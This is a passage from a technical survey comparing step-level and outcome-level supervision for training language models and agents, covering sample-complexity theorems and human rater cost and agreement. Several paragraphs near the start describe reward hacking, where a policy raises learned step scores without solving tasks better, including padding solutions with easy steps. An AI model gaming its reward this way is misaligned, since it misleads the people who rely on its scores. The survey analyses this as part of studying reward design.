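2. It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be too poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A learned step scorer inevitably invites *reward hacking*, in which the policy finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. Retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more computing and complicates the system.

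The DeepSeek team accepted that process reward models are good at reranking solutions and guiding a search, but concluded that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit didn't justify the computation they require. The first two reasons match what ProcessBench and the Qwen study found. The third is an engineering judgement, and it doesn't rule out systems that use step scores only where answer checking fails.

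*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes such a system. It extends GRPO, a common algorithm that has the model write a group of solutions to each problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If all the solutions fail, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, all eight solutions in a group fail 85% of the time. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 46% of the MATH training problems gave no reward at the start, and 40% still gave none after one pass through the data.

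Reward hacking can undermine the obvious remedy of replacing the answer check with the product or minimum of the step scores. When Agrawal and colleagues optimised combined step scores directly, the scores rose during training while the share of correct answers stayed flat. DeepSeek's researchers had warned about this problem.

VeriGate uses the answer check whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. Only when every attempt fails does it turn to a process reward model. Each step then gets credit for its own score and the scores of all the steps after it:

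$$c_j = r_j + r_{j+1} + \cdots + r_S ,$$

where $r_j$ is the score of step $j$ and $S$ is the number of steps. The algorithm subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two failed attempts have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, 0.2, 0.1. Their credits are 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 1.2, 0.3, 0.1, with an average of 0.73. The second step of the first attempt is above the average, so the model becomes more likely to write it. The second step of the other attempt is below, so the model becomes less likely to write that one.

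Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, and that reward hacking decreased. They also prove that the method is unaffected by any trick that adds the same amount to every credit in a group or multiplies them all by the same positive number.

That guarantee is narrower than it sounds, because a writing style that raises every *step score* by 0.1 still changes what the model learns. It raises the credit of the last step by 0.1 and that of the first step in a ten-step solution by 1. If scores are never negative, padding a solution with easy steps also raises the credit of every earlier step. The gate is probably the stronger protection, because it limits how often the model can gain from inflated step scores.

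In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the model builds its solution from operations with declared input and output types, and a program, rather than a learned scorer, checks each step against those declarations. This check needs no step labels and is much harder to fool than a learned scorer. But it covers only what the declarations specify, so a useless step can still pass.

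## When step labels are statistically needed

Step labels beat outcome labels in several experiments on written reasoning, but those experiments don't show whether the step labels carried more information or the researchers had better methods for using them. Statistical theory can separate these explanations by comparing how much data the best possible learner needs with each kind of label. The comparison measures how many more recorded trajectories the learner needs to find an equally good policy when each trajectory of $H$ steps has one label for the whole instead of $H$ step labels.

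Learning without step labels requires from about $H$ times as many samples to exponentially many, depending on what counts as success and which trajectories the dataset contains.

### Coverage

A learner that can't try anything new depends on what its data happen to include. If the robot with the cup never set it down gently in any recording, no label will show that a gentle placement works. Theorists measure this with a *coverage* coefficient. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the data. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the two policies' visits to any state-action pair:

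$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)} .$$

If $C = 2$ for a good policy, that policy visits no pair more than twice as often as it appears in the data. Large values of $C$ mean poor coverage.

The same ratio can be much larger for whole trajectories. Suppose the robot chooses between two grips at each of 20 steps, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always makes the right choice takes each right action twice as often as it appears in the data, so $C = 2$. But its complete trajectory appears in the data only once in $2^{20}$ attempts, or about a million. The usual theoretical case for step labels was that outcome labels would seem to need coverage of complete trajectories, since each label applies to a complete trajectory.

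### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that coverage of single state-action pairs is enough when the return is the sum of the step rewards. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the trajectories into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the reward function whose step scores add up most closely to the labelled totals $R$, by least squares:
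$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2 .$$
3. Use $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half.
4. Run any offline algorithm that expects step rewards.

With $n$ labelled trajectories, returns between 0 and 1, and a finite list $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the estimated return of a policy $\pi$ is wrong by at most the order of

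$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log|\mathcal R|}{n}} .$$

The number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as $H^3$, not as $2^H$.

This is surprising because a good fit to the totals doesn't guarantee a good fit to the steps. In the two-step cup task, rewards P and Q add up to the same return as each other for any attempt, but Q is 3 higher than P for a jerky lift and 3 lower for whatever step follows it.

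But this kind of error does no harm. Every trajectory that passes through the state after a jerky lift has an error of +3 when it arrives and accumulates an error of −3 afterwards, so the errors cancel for any policy. Jia and colleagues show that something similar holds in general. If the errors before some state varied between trajectories, the later errors couldn't cancel them, because what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The totals would then be wrong in the data, and least squares would have corrected them. So for every state that appears often in the data, the errors before it must be nearly constant, and so must the errors after it. A new policy can therefore combine beginnings and endings that never appeared together in the data, and its totals will still be about right. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at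 most $C$ times as often.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two kinds of supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than a basic lack of information. Their theorem supports this only up to polynomial factors in $H$. For a 20-step solution, $H$ is 20 and $H^2$ is 400, and either factor would matter a great deal to someone paying for labels.

Coverage is also hard to achieve with language models, because their state is the whole text so far and only one path leads to each state. Covering the last state-action pair therefore means covering the complete trajectory, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge for token-level training. The theorem still holds, but $C$ may be extremely large. Step labels alone don't fix this, because a learner that uses them needs coverage too. With or without step labels, the learner has to rely on a model that generalises across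 texts with the same meaning.

### Which step reward to use

Rollout labels such as Math-Shepherd's estimate a step's long-run value $Q^\mu(s,a)$ under the policy $\mu$ that generates the continuations. Jia and colleagues prove that adding up these values can lead to the wrong policy, but adding up advantages, $Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$, cannot.

Suppose the robot can immediately hand the cup to someone for rewards of 1 and then 0, or carry it to the table for rewards of 0 and then 0.6. If $\mu$ chooses each option half the time, the starting state is worth 0.8.

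| Plan | True rewards | $Q$ as reward | Advantage as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Carry | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | −0.2 + 0 = −0.2 |

The $Q$-values count the later reward twice, once when the robot sets off and once when it arrives, so the worse plan gets the higher total. The advantages rank the plans correctly because, for any policy $\pi$, their expected sum equals the return of $\pi$ minus the return of $\mu$, and the return of $\mu$ is constant. In effect, the advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with $\Phi = V^\mu$. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which training on $Q$-values loses at least a third of the largest possible return.

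In the pen problem, the continuations reached the right answer 75% of the time from step 2 and 12.5% of the time from step 3. Step 3 therefore has an advantage of $0.125 - 0.75 = -0.625$ but a $Q$-value of +0.125, so the wrong step still adds to the total if steps are scored by $Q$-value. A padding step after step 2 that changes nothing would add 0 under advantages and another 0.75 under $Q$-values.

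### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out the polynomial factor. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, so returns run from 0 to $H$. The outcome label can be noisy, as long as it equals the return on average. Their algorithm fits step rewards and long-run values together and judges each policy pessimistically where data are scarce. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best return, it needs on the order of

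$$\frac{H^4\,C(\pi^*)}{\epsilon^2}$$

trajectories, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. They also construct problems with $C \le 2$ in which every algorithm needs at least the order of $H^4/\epsilon^2$. For data with step labels, they cite an earlier lower bound of $H^3/\epsilon^2$. Comparing worst cases, then, one label for the whole costs an extra factor of $H$. These counts omit constants and logarithms. One of the logarithms, that of the number of candidate reward functions, can itself grow with $H$ if every step has its own unknown reward.

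The hard problems are chains with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the environment, so exploration isn't what makes them hard. A rough calculation gives the $H^4$. Suppose the better action at each step earns $\delta$ more than the other. The noise in the label can be of order $H$, so detecting this difference takes about $H^2/\delta^2$ trajectories. A policy that chooses the wrong action at a fixed share of steps loses about $H\delta$. Setting this loss equal to $\epsilon$ gives $\delta = \epsilon/H$, and therefore about $H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories.

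Pairwise comparisons do almost as well as numerical outcome labels in how the number of labels needed depends on $H$ and $C$. Ren and Xie replace least squares with the Bradley–Terry loss and get the same dependence, multiplied by constants that describe the rater. These constants can be very large. If the formula applies directly to returns between 0 and 10, the main one multiplies the number of comparisons by about 44,000. It is this large because the bound has to cover pairs whose returns differ by 10, where the rater's answer is almost certain in advance and so carries almost no information. Jia and colleagues have a similar exponential factor in their bound for comparisons and attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model itself. The result is therefore useful for raters who compare trajectories of similar quality, but much less so for those who mostly compare good trajectories with very bad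 ones.

### Learners that gather their own data

An agent that can act in its environment can collect its own trajectories. For this setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces coverage with *coverability*, the coverage that the best possible dataset would give for every policy under consideration. If coverability is $C_{\text{cov}}$ and the reward and value functions have about $d$ parameters, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\,d H^3/\epsilon^2$ trajectories. This is within a factor of about $H$ of what a comparable algorithm with step rewards needs. Returns here lie between 0 and 1, so the $H^3$ isn't comparable with Ren and Xie's powers of $H$. The same rate holds for pairwise comparisons, apart from constants that depend on the rater.

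In each round, the agent collects trajectories in which it follows its new policy for the first step, the first two steps, and so on up to $H$, and a fixed reference policy for the remaining steps. These trajectories help it work out which part of the new policy changed the outcome, even though every label covers a whole trajectory.

Chen and colleagues also show that fitting a reward model to the outcomes first and then exploring with it can fail forever, because a wrong model can lead the agent to places where it never collects the data that would correct the model. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing rewards and values together, favouring combinations that fit the data and have a high predicted return.

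They also found a two-step task that is impractical to learn from outcome labels, so long trajectories aren't the only source of difficulty. The reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers through a simple formula. With step rewards, about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ trajectories are enough. With outcomes alone, the number grows exponentially in $d$, because the task becomes as hard as a known problem in which most guesses at an unknown direction return the same uninformative reward. Step labels let the learner exploit a simple reward formula even when coverability is very poor, but outcome labels may not.

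### When every step has to be right

So far the return has been a sum, so a trajectory with one bad step still earns most of the reward. That doesn't suit a proof, which earns nothing if one step is false. Ren and Xie model this case by multiplying step rewards of 0 or 1, so the outcome is 1 only if every step succeeds. They prove that any offline learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even in a deterministic environment with $C \le 2$.

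A combination lock shows why step labels can be needed. At each of 20 steps, one of two actions is right. The recorded attempts are random sequences of actions, so about one in a million opens the lock. All the others are labelled 0, whether they contain one mistake or 20. With step labels, a single attempt reveals the whole combination, because a "wrong" at any step means the other action is right.

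The format of the step labels also matters. If the rater stops at the first mistake, as in PRM800K, a recorded attempt reveals step 10 only if its first nine choices were right, which happens once in 512 attempts. A thousand recorded attempts would reveal about the first ten steps. The learner needs far fewer labelled attempts if it can make new ones that begin with the steps it already knows. Each attempt then reveals two more steps on average, so about ten attempts are enough.

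The lock example is too pessimistic for language models because they don't choose at random. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, completes 20 steps without error in 36% of its attempts, so its outcome labels are a useful mix of successes and failures.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) examines when outcome training teaches such a model the right steps. It compares the model's chance of final success after taking a particular step with its chance after not taking it. Training on successful attempts makes the step more likely if the ratio of the first chance to the second is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1, whether or not the step is correct. When the right steps have a clear enough advantage throughout training, the number of training updates needed grows only with the square of the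 solution's length.

A weak model can lack this advantage. Suppose it gets the price of the pens right 30% of the time when it guesses, but only 20% of the time when it starts the proper calculation. The ratio for starting properly is then 0.67, so outcome training teaches the model to guess. Feedback from a rater who checks whether steps are correct would push it towards the calculation instead. Barzilai and colleagues also have the model retry each problem until it succeeds, and they leave the failures out of their count of updates. If successes are as rare as they are with the lock, most of the attempts go into getting the first one.

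*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about models that judge solutions. If the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, a model must pick up information about the steps to predict outcomes well. This may be why Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model agreed with human step labels so often. The argument weakens when the steps determine success only indirectly.

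### How the signal from an early step fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how far back from the outcome a learner can still tell a sound step from a faulty one. The paper treats both factory lines and chains of reasoning as processes in which the state after each step depends on the state before it. Later steps can rescue a bad state or spoil a good one, which obscures the effect of earlier steps.

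Let $\Delta^2$ measure how differently a sound and a faulty step $t$ leave the process, and let $\eta$ be the largest share of such a difference that can survive one further step. (The measure is the chi-squared divergence, a squared distance between two probability distributions.) At the outcome, the remaining difference is at most

$$\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2 ,$$

and telling the two cases apart takes about $1/(\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2)$ outcome labels. With $n$ labels, the learner can therefore look back about

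$$H_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps, which Emadi calls the critical horizon.

The paper's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, $\eta = 0.85$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and 10,000 tested wafers. These values are easier to picture in a process with only two situations, good and bad. An $\eta$ of 0.85 means that the situation flips about 4% of the time at each step. A signal of 0.2 means, for instance, that a sound step leaves things good 72% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. The critical horizon is

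$$\frac{\ln(10{,}000 \times 0.2)}{\ln(1/0.85)} = \frac{7.60}{0.163} \approx 47 \text{ steps},$$

so the earliest stages of the line are just out of reach. With $\eta = 0.9$, the horizon is 72 steps and the final test is enough. More data help slowly. At $\eta = 0.85$, ten times as many wafers add only 14 steps, and looking back 100 steps would take about 57 million.

With checkpoints, where someone inspects the process partway through, the learner only has to trace a fault as far as the next checkpoint. Even spacing is best when every step blurs the signal equally, but if some steps blur it more, each checkpoint should be as far along as the remaining signal allows. This places checkpoints closer together where the signal fades fastest.

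The table applies Emadi's formula to the 50-stage line, assuming that checkpoints make no errors. Each checkpoint counts as one judgement, and so does the final test.

| Checkpoints before the end | Longest gap | Trajectories needed | Judgements in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 16,900 | 16,900 |
| 1 | 25 | 291 | 582 |
| 4 | 10 | 26 | 130 |
| 9 | 5 | 12 | 120 |
| 49 (every step) | 1 | 6 | 300 |

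A single checkpoint in the middle removes most of the work of detecting a fault. Labelling every step requires the fewest trajectories but more than twice as many judgements as a checkpoint every five steps. These are minimum numbers for detecting a fault at the worst-placed step, so the ratios between them are more informative than their absolute values. For longer processes, the number of checkpoints has to grow almost in proportion to $H$ (as $H/\log H$) to keep the number of trajectories polynomial.

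Generating many continuations from the same point is another way to get more outcomes. If the results of $W$ continuations have a correlation of $\rho$, Emadi shows that they are worth only

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, a hundred continuations are worth 4.8, and even an unlimited number would extend the critical horizon by only about ten steps in the example. In Emadi's test on grade-school maths problems, a language model's continuations had a correlation of about 0.49, and their effective number levelled off at 2.2.

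This limit applies to averages over many starting points. If a model independently samples a hundred continuations from one fixed beginning, they give a hundred independent observations of that beginning. But the difference to be detected may be tiny. At 47 steps from the end, the sound and faulty steps in the two-situation example change the chance of success by half a percentage point, and detecting that takes on the order of 10,000 continuations.

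Emadi tested the fading only on synthetic chains, where it matched the formula. The 0.85 is an illustration. A model that corrects its own mistakes would have a lower $\eta$ than one whose mistakes all carry through to its answer.

### Why the theorems disagree

| Result | What counts as success | Outcome labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues; Ren and Xie | Sum of step rewards, good coverage | Polynomial in $H$ |
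| Chen and colleagues, general algorithm | Sum of step rewards, good coverability | Polynomial in $H$ |
| Chen and colleagues, two-step task | Sum of two rewards with $d$ unknowns | Exponential in $d$ |
| Ren and Xie, all-success case | Every step right | $2^H$ |
| Emadi | Good final situation | Exponential in the distance from step to outcome |

Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues to coverage, since the coverage coefficient can become very large when every step may fail. If the recorded policy gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 100 steps without error about once in 38,000 attempts. A perfect policy does so every time, so the coverage coefficient for finishing without error is about 38,000. If the recorded policy gets each step right 99% of the time, the coefficient is only 2.7.

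The combination lock is an apparent counterexample, because outcome labels fail on it despite good coverage. Its coverage is good because its state records only the step number. If the state also recorded whether any mistake had occurred, success would be an ordinary reward at the last step, and the return would again be a sum. But the coverage coefficient would rise from 2 to $2^H$, because the data almost never reach the last step without a mistake. The same difficulty can therefore be described as all-or-nothing success with good coverage or as additive success with very poor coverage.

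Signals can fade even when coverage is good. In the two-situation process, the data visit both situations constantly. The sample requirement is exponential because Emadi asks whether a learner can detect the effect of a particular step. Detecting an effect of size $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples in any setting, and here the effect shrinks exponentially with distance. Jia and colleagues ask only that the final policy lose little, and a policy that gets such a step wrong loses half a percentage point.

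That makes the critical horizon less of a concern when only the outcome matters, but early steps can still be important. An early step may have little effect now only because the later steps are unreliable, and it can matter much more once they improve. If the reasoning itself has to be sound, a faulty step matters even when the answer is right.

### Trajectories read and labels given

Ren and Xie count trajectories, but each trajectory with step labels has $H$ labels, so $H^3/\epsilon^2$ trajectories have $H^4/\epsilon^2$ labels, the same order as the number of outcome labels. The table shows this for a policy that loses at most 10% of the largest possible return, and it omits constants and coverage.

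| Steps | Outcome labels: trajectories | Outcome labels: labels | Step labels: trajectories | Step labels: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under additive reward, this suggests that step labels reduce the number of trajectories people have to read but not the number of labels they have to give. The inference is loose because the $H^3$ is a lower bound, so step labels could save less, and because the two worst cases come from different problems. On a single problem, the saving can be larger.

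The chain with two actions per step illustrates the second point. The number of labels needed depends on how noisy judgements of whole trajectories are compared with judgements of single steps. These are again rough calculations that leave out constants, except in the first row.

| Noise in the labels | Outcome labels: trajectories and labels | Step labels: trajectories | Step labels: labels |
|---|---|---|---|
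| None | $H+1$ | 2 | $2H$ |
| Independent noise at each step, summed in the outcome | $H^3/\epsilon^2$ | $H^2/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3/\epsilon^2$ |
| Outcome noise as wide as the range of returns | $H^4/\epsilon^2$ | $H^2/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3/\epsilon^2$ |

Without noise, learning from exact totals takes about half as many labels as learning from exact step rewards, because the learner can work out the step rewards by solving simultaneous equations. In the second row, both formats need the same number of labels. Step labels require fewer labels as well as less reading only in the third row.

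*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a different count for learning to verify chains of reasoning in which no step is redundant. For chains of $H$ steps, step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about $H/\ln H$, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. If each example is a fully labelled chain, the learner needs fewer chains but about $\ln H$ times as many labels in total, which is three times as many for 20 steps.

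The balance shifts heavily toward step labels when success is all-or-nothing. For the 20-step lock, 20 step labels on one attempt replace about a million outcome labels. Most real tasks probably lie somewhere in between, and with human raters the better choice may depend on how noisy each kind of label is. A single overall score for a long solution may well have a larger error than 20 small judgements combined. When the answer can be checked, the outcome label has almost no noise, so step labels need some other advantage to be worth collecting.

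## What each format costs the people who give it

Rater time is a better measure for comparing formats than the number of labels, because one label may take two seconds and another ten minutes.

### A simple cost model

Suppose the rater reads or watches $n$ items at $r$ seconds each, then makes $m$ decisions at $d$ seconds each. The answer takes

$$T = n\,r + m\,d$$

seconds. If it carries $I$ bits, the rater supplies $60\,I/T$ bits per minute. Mistakes lower $I$ and leave $T$ unchanged.

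The table shows this calculation for long written responses. The times are assumptions. The rater takes 60 seconds to read a response and 10 seconds to choose between two responses or judge one step. To rank responses, the rater sorts them two at a time, which takes up to five decisions for four responses and up to 19 for nine. Without errors, each answer carries its maximum number of bits. With errors, the rater picks the better of two responses 84% of the time, and rankings of four and nine replace 3.8 and 12.3 such comparisons, as calculated earlier from the Plackett–Luce model. For the step labels, 90% of steps are good and the rater mislabels one step in ten.

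| Answer | Items read | Decisions | Minutes | Bits per minute, no errors | Bits, with errors | Bits per minute, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Ranking of nine | 9 | 19 | 12.2 | 1.52 | 4.5 | 0.37 |
| Ten step labels | 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 3.75 | 2.1 | 0.79 |

Ranking is more efficient than comparing separate pairs here because it requires less reading, but slow decisions can cancel that advantage. A ranking of four is more efficient only if a decision takes less than three times as long as reading one response. For a ranking of nine, the limit is 2.3 times.

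The advantage of ranking also disappears if raters make enough extra mistakes on long lists. Given the times in the table, a rise in the error rate from 16% to 23% would cancel the advantage of a ranking of four, and a rise to 26% would cancel that of a ranking of nine. How much people's error rate rises between a pair and a ranking of nine matters most for this comparison, but no published study appears to have measured it.

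The estimate for step labels depends even more on the assumed decision time. Ten step labels yield no more bits per minute than one pairwise comparison if each label takes about 70 seconds, which is plausible for a hard proof. But comparing two such proofs would then take far longer than the assumed 10 seconds, because the rater would have to check both. A bit about where an error lies may also be worth more or less to the learner than a bit about which response is better.

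### How long judgements take

There is some evidence that careful reading takes up most of the time. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, logged how long people spent on pairs of long responses about a source document. Choosing the better response took 419 seconds. It took 455 seconds, only 9% more, when people first highlighted good and bad passages in both responses and ticked reasons for each highlight.

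Annotators could hardly make about ten highlights and tick forty boxes in an extra 36 seconds, so the highlighting probably replaced some of the thinking that a careful comparison needs anyway. CH-Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, and trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. In human comparisons, this model had an Elo score of 1634 and a model trained on the plain choices scored 1465, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The gap could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points, and both the rewriting and the extra labels contributed to it.

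In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven experiments, each with 100 participants, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some participants gave every item a number, and the rest saw the items in pairs and chose the one they thought should have the higher number. To compare accuracy, Shah and colleagues converted the numbers into choices between pairs. Two of the tasks, on taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so their "error" is how often participants disagreed.

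| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
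| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every task, but people comparing items probably gave about half as many answers. If so, comparing took clearly less time per answer only for spelling mistakes and distances, and it took more time per answer for taglines.

The scores and comparisons behind the accuracy result had different kinds of noise, so people evidently don't compare two items by scoring each one first. Scores seem to contain more information because any two can be turned into a comparison, but *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that this argument assumes both have the same kind of noise. This matters for step labels, which are closer to scores than to comparisons because the rater judges each step against an internal standard.

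Shah and colleagues also prove that comparing gives better estimates than scoring when the noise in comparisons is low enough. Their theory doesn't give the threshold in most cases, because its upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. They recommend a small pilot on items with known answers, which is cheap and probably more reliable than any general rule.

Later studies differ on how much time people save by comparing items instead of scoring them. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a comparison took 8 to 14 seconds and a score took 25 to 29. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in a test with eight participants, because each answer took only about 10 seconds and participants spent much of that time reading the caption.

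Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by scoring them individually and by comparing them in pairs. Going by the total hours, scoring a painting on five qualities took about 34 seconds, and comparing two paintings on the same qualities took about 42. But scoring took 7 expert-hours altogether and the comparisons took 108, because each expert compared 612 pairs drawn from only 50 paintings.

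The comparisons gave more consistent rankings than the scores. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts rank the paintings identically, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the format itself, but their controls match the number of judgements or experts, not the hours spent. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' scores took about an hour and a half and correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. The two target rankings differ, so this isn't a strict test, but it gives no reason to think that comparing was a more efficient use of experts' time. The experts may also have made more comparisons than they needed, since in a trial with a model's judgements, accuracy levelled off well before 612 pairs.

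Most published time figures for expert step labels are totals. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of step labels on solutions to very hard maths problems, took more than 500 hours of work, including three rounds of review. In *Counsel* (2026), people checked errors that a judge model had flagged in the work of AI agents, which took about 20 minutes per trajectory on one benchmark and 30 on another that involved code. Outcome labels can also take a long time. For *OSReward* (2026), three people labelled each trajectory of a computer-using agent as a pass or a fail and reviewers checked the results, which took about 800 hours in total. None of these figures separates reading from judging, so they don't show how much time step labels add once someone has read the trajectory.

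### Best–worst scaling, and ratings beside preferences

In *best–worst scaling*, a rater names the best and the worst of four items. This settles the order of five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. There are 12 possible answers, so each carries at most 3.58 bits, one bit less than a full ranking. An item's score is the percentage of its appearances in which raters called it best, minus the percentage in which they called it worst.

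Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with ratings from −4 to 4 as ways to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. They split the answers randomly in half and checked how well the rankings from the two halves agreed. With the same number of answers, the correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", with correlations of 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

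Best–worst scaling with three answers per term was as reliable as ten ratings per term. But each answer involves reading four terms and making two choices, so three answers take 12 readings and six choices, compared with ten of each for the ratings. This is probably less work for single words, which take almost no time to read. For page-long responses, the rater would read slightly more. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure how much mental effort each format takes.

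Ratings in their study were also unstable. When people rated the same term again minutes to days later, 37% of the ratings changed, more often after longer gaps.

Ratings and comparisons can complement each other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two responses on qualities such as helpfulness, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. In 45.5% of the cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them, so the five-point scale was too coarse to record some differences that they could see.

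Raters often disagreed about the direction and strength of a preference. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, then discarded pairs where even those differed widely, and finally those whose average rating was close to a tie. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this rise is automatic because the filter selects ratings that agree. The filter removed about 30% of the pairs, and most pairs had three to five raters, so each remaining pair required more than four judgements on average.

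Ratings and comparisons produced almost equally good reward models. On the RewardBench test, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and the best model trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. The comparison model was trained with the strength of each preference, and scored 91.5 without it. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7. Raters saw the same responses in both formats, but the time they spent wasn't matched, so these results don't show which format is the better use of an hour. They do suggest that it's worth asking raters how strong each preference is, since they have already read both responses.

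### How often raters agree

Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is very common. Two raters who call 90% of steps good at random will agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.

Three datasets report how well annotators agreed when judging AI agents. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts labelled every step taken by tool-using agents. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people judged whether single actions by a computer-using agent served the user's task. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four people judged whether an agent operating a phone had succeeded. That paper reports 88.4% agreement, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77 because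 successes and failures were about equally common.

| Study | What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Which of two paintings is better | 0.37 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Which of two long responses is better | 0.47 |
| Wang and colleagues | How much better one response is, before filtering | 0.49 |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Whether the whole task succeeded | about 0.77 |
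| *AgentProcessBench* | Each step | 0.77 |
| *When Actions Go Off-Task* | Each action | 0.84 |

The agreement figures in the table come from different kinds of judgment, so they don't show that step labels are more reliable than comparisons. Whether an agent pressed the wrong button usually has a correct answer, while which of two paintings is better is partly a matter of taste. The fairest comparison in the table is between whole tasks and single steps, where agreement is the same. The highest figure is also partly due to an annotator having already removed uninformative actions such as waiting.

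Other evidence suggests that steps are harder to judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with people's and found that they agreed less on the process than on the outcome in all three of its settings. It attributes this to process judgments being more subjective.

Agreement falls sharply when raters choose what to label. CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement on which passages to highlight. Their raters did not have to mark every good or bad passage, so they may have noticed different things without disagreeing. A learner therefore can't safely treat unmarked passages as good. Requiring a label on every step avoids this problem but takes more work.

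### Effort and fatigue

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared how demanding different formats feel. Half of the 144 participants taught a simulated lunar lander, and the other half taught a program to caption images. Everyone in the lander group piloted the lander themselves, gave a thumbs up or down to a video of a landing, chose the better of two videos, and used a slider to mark the best part of a video.

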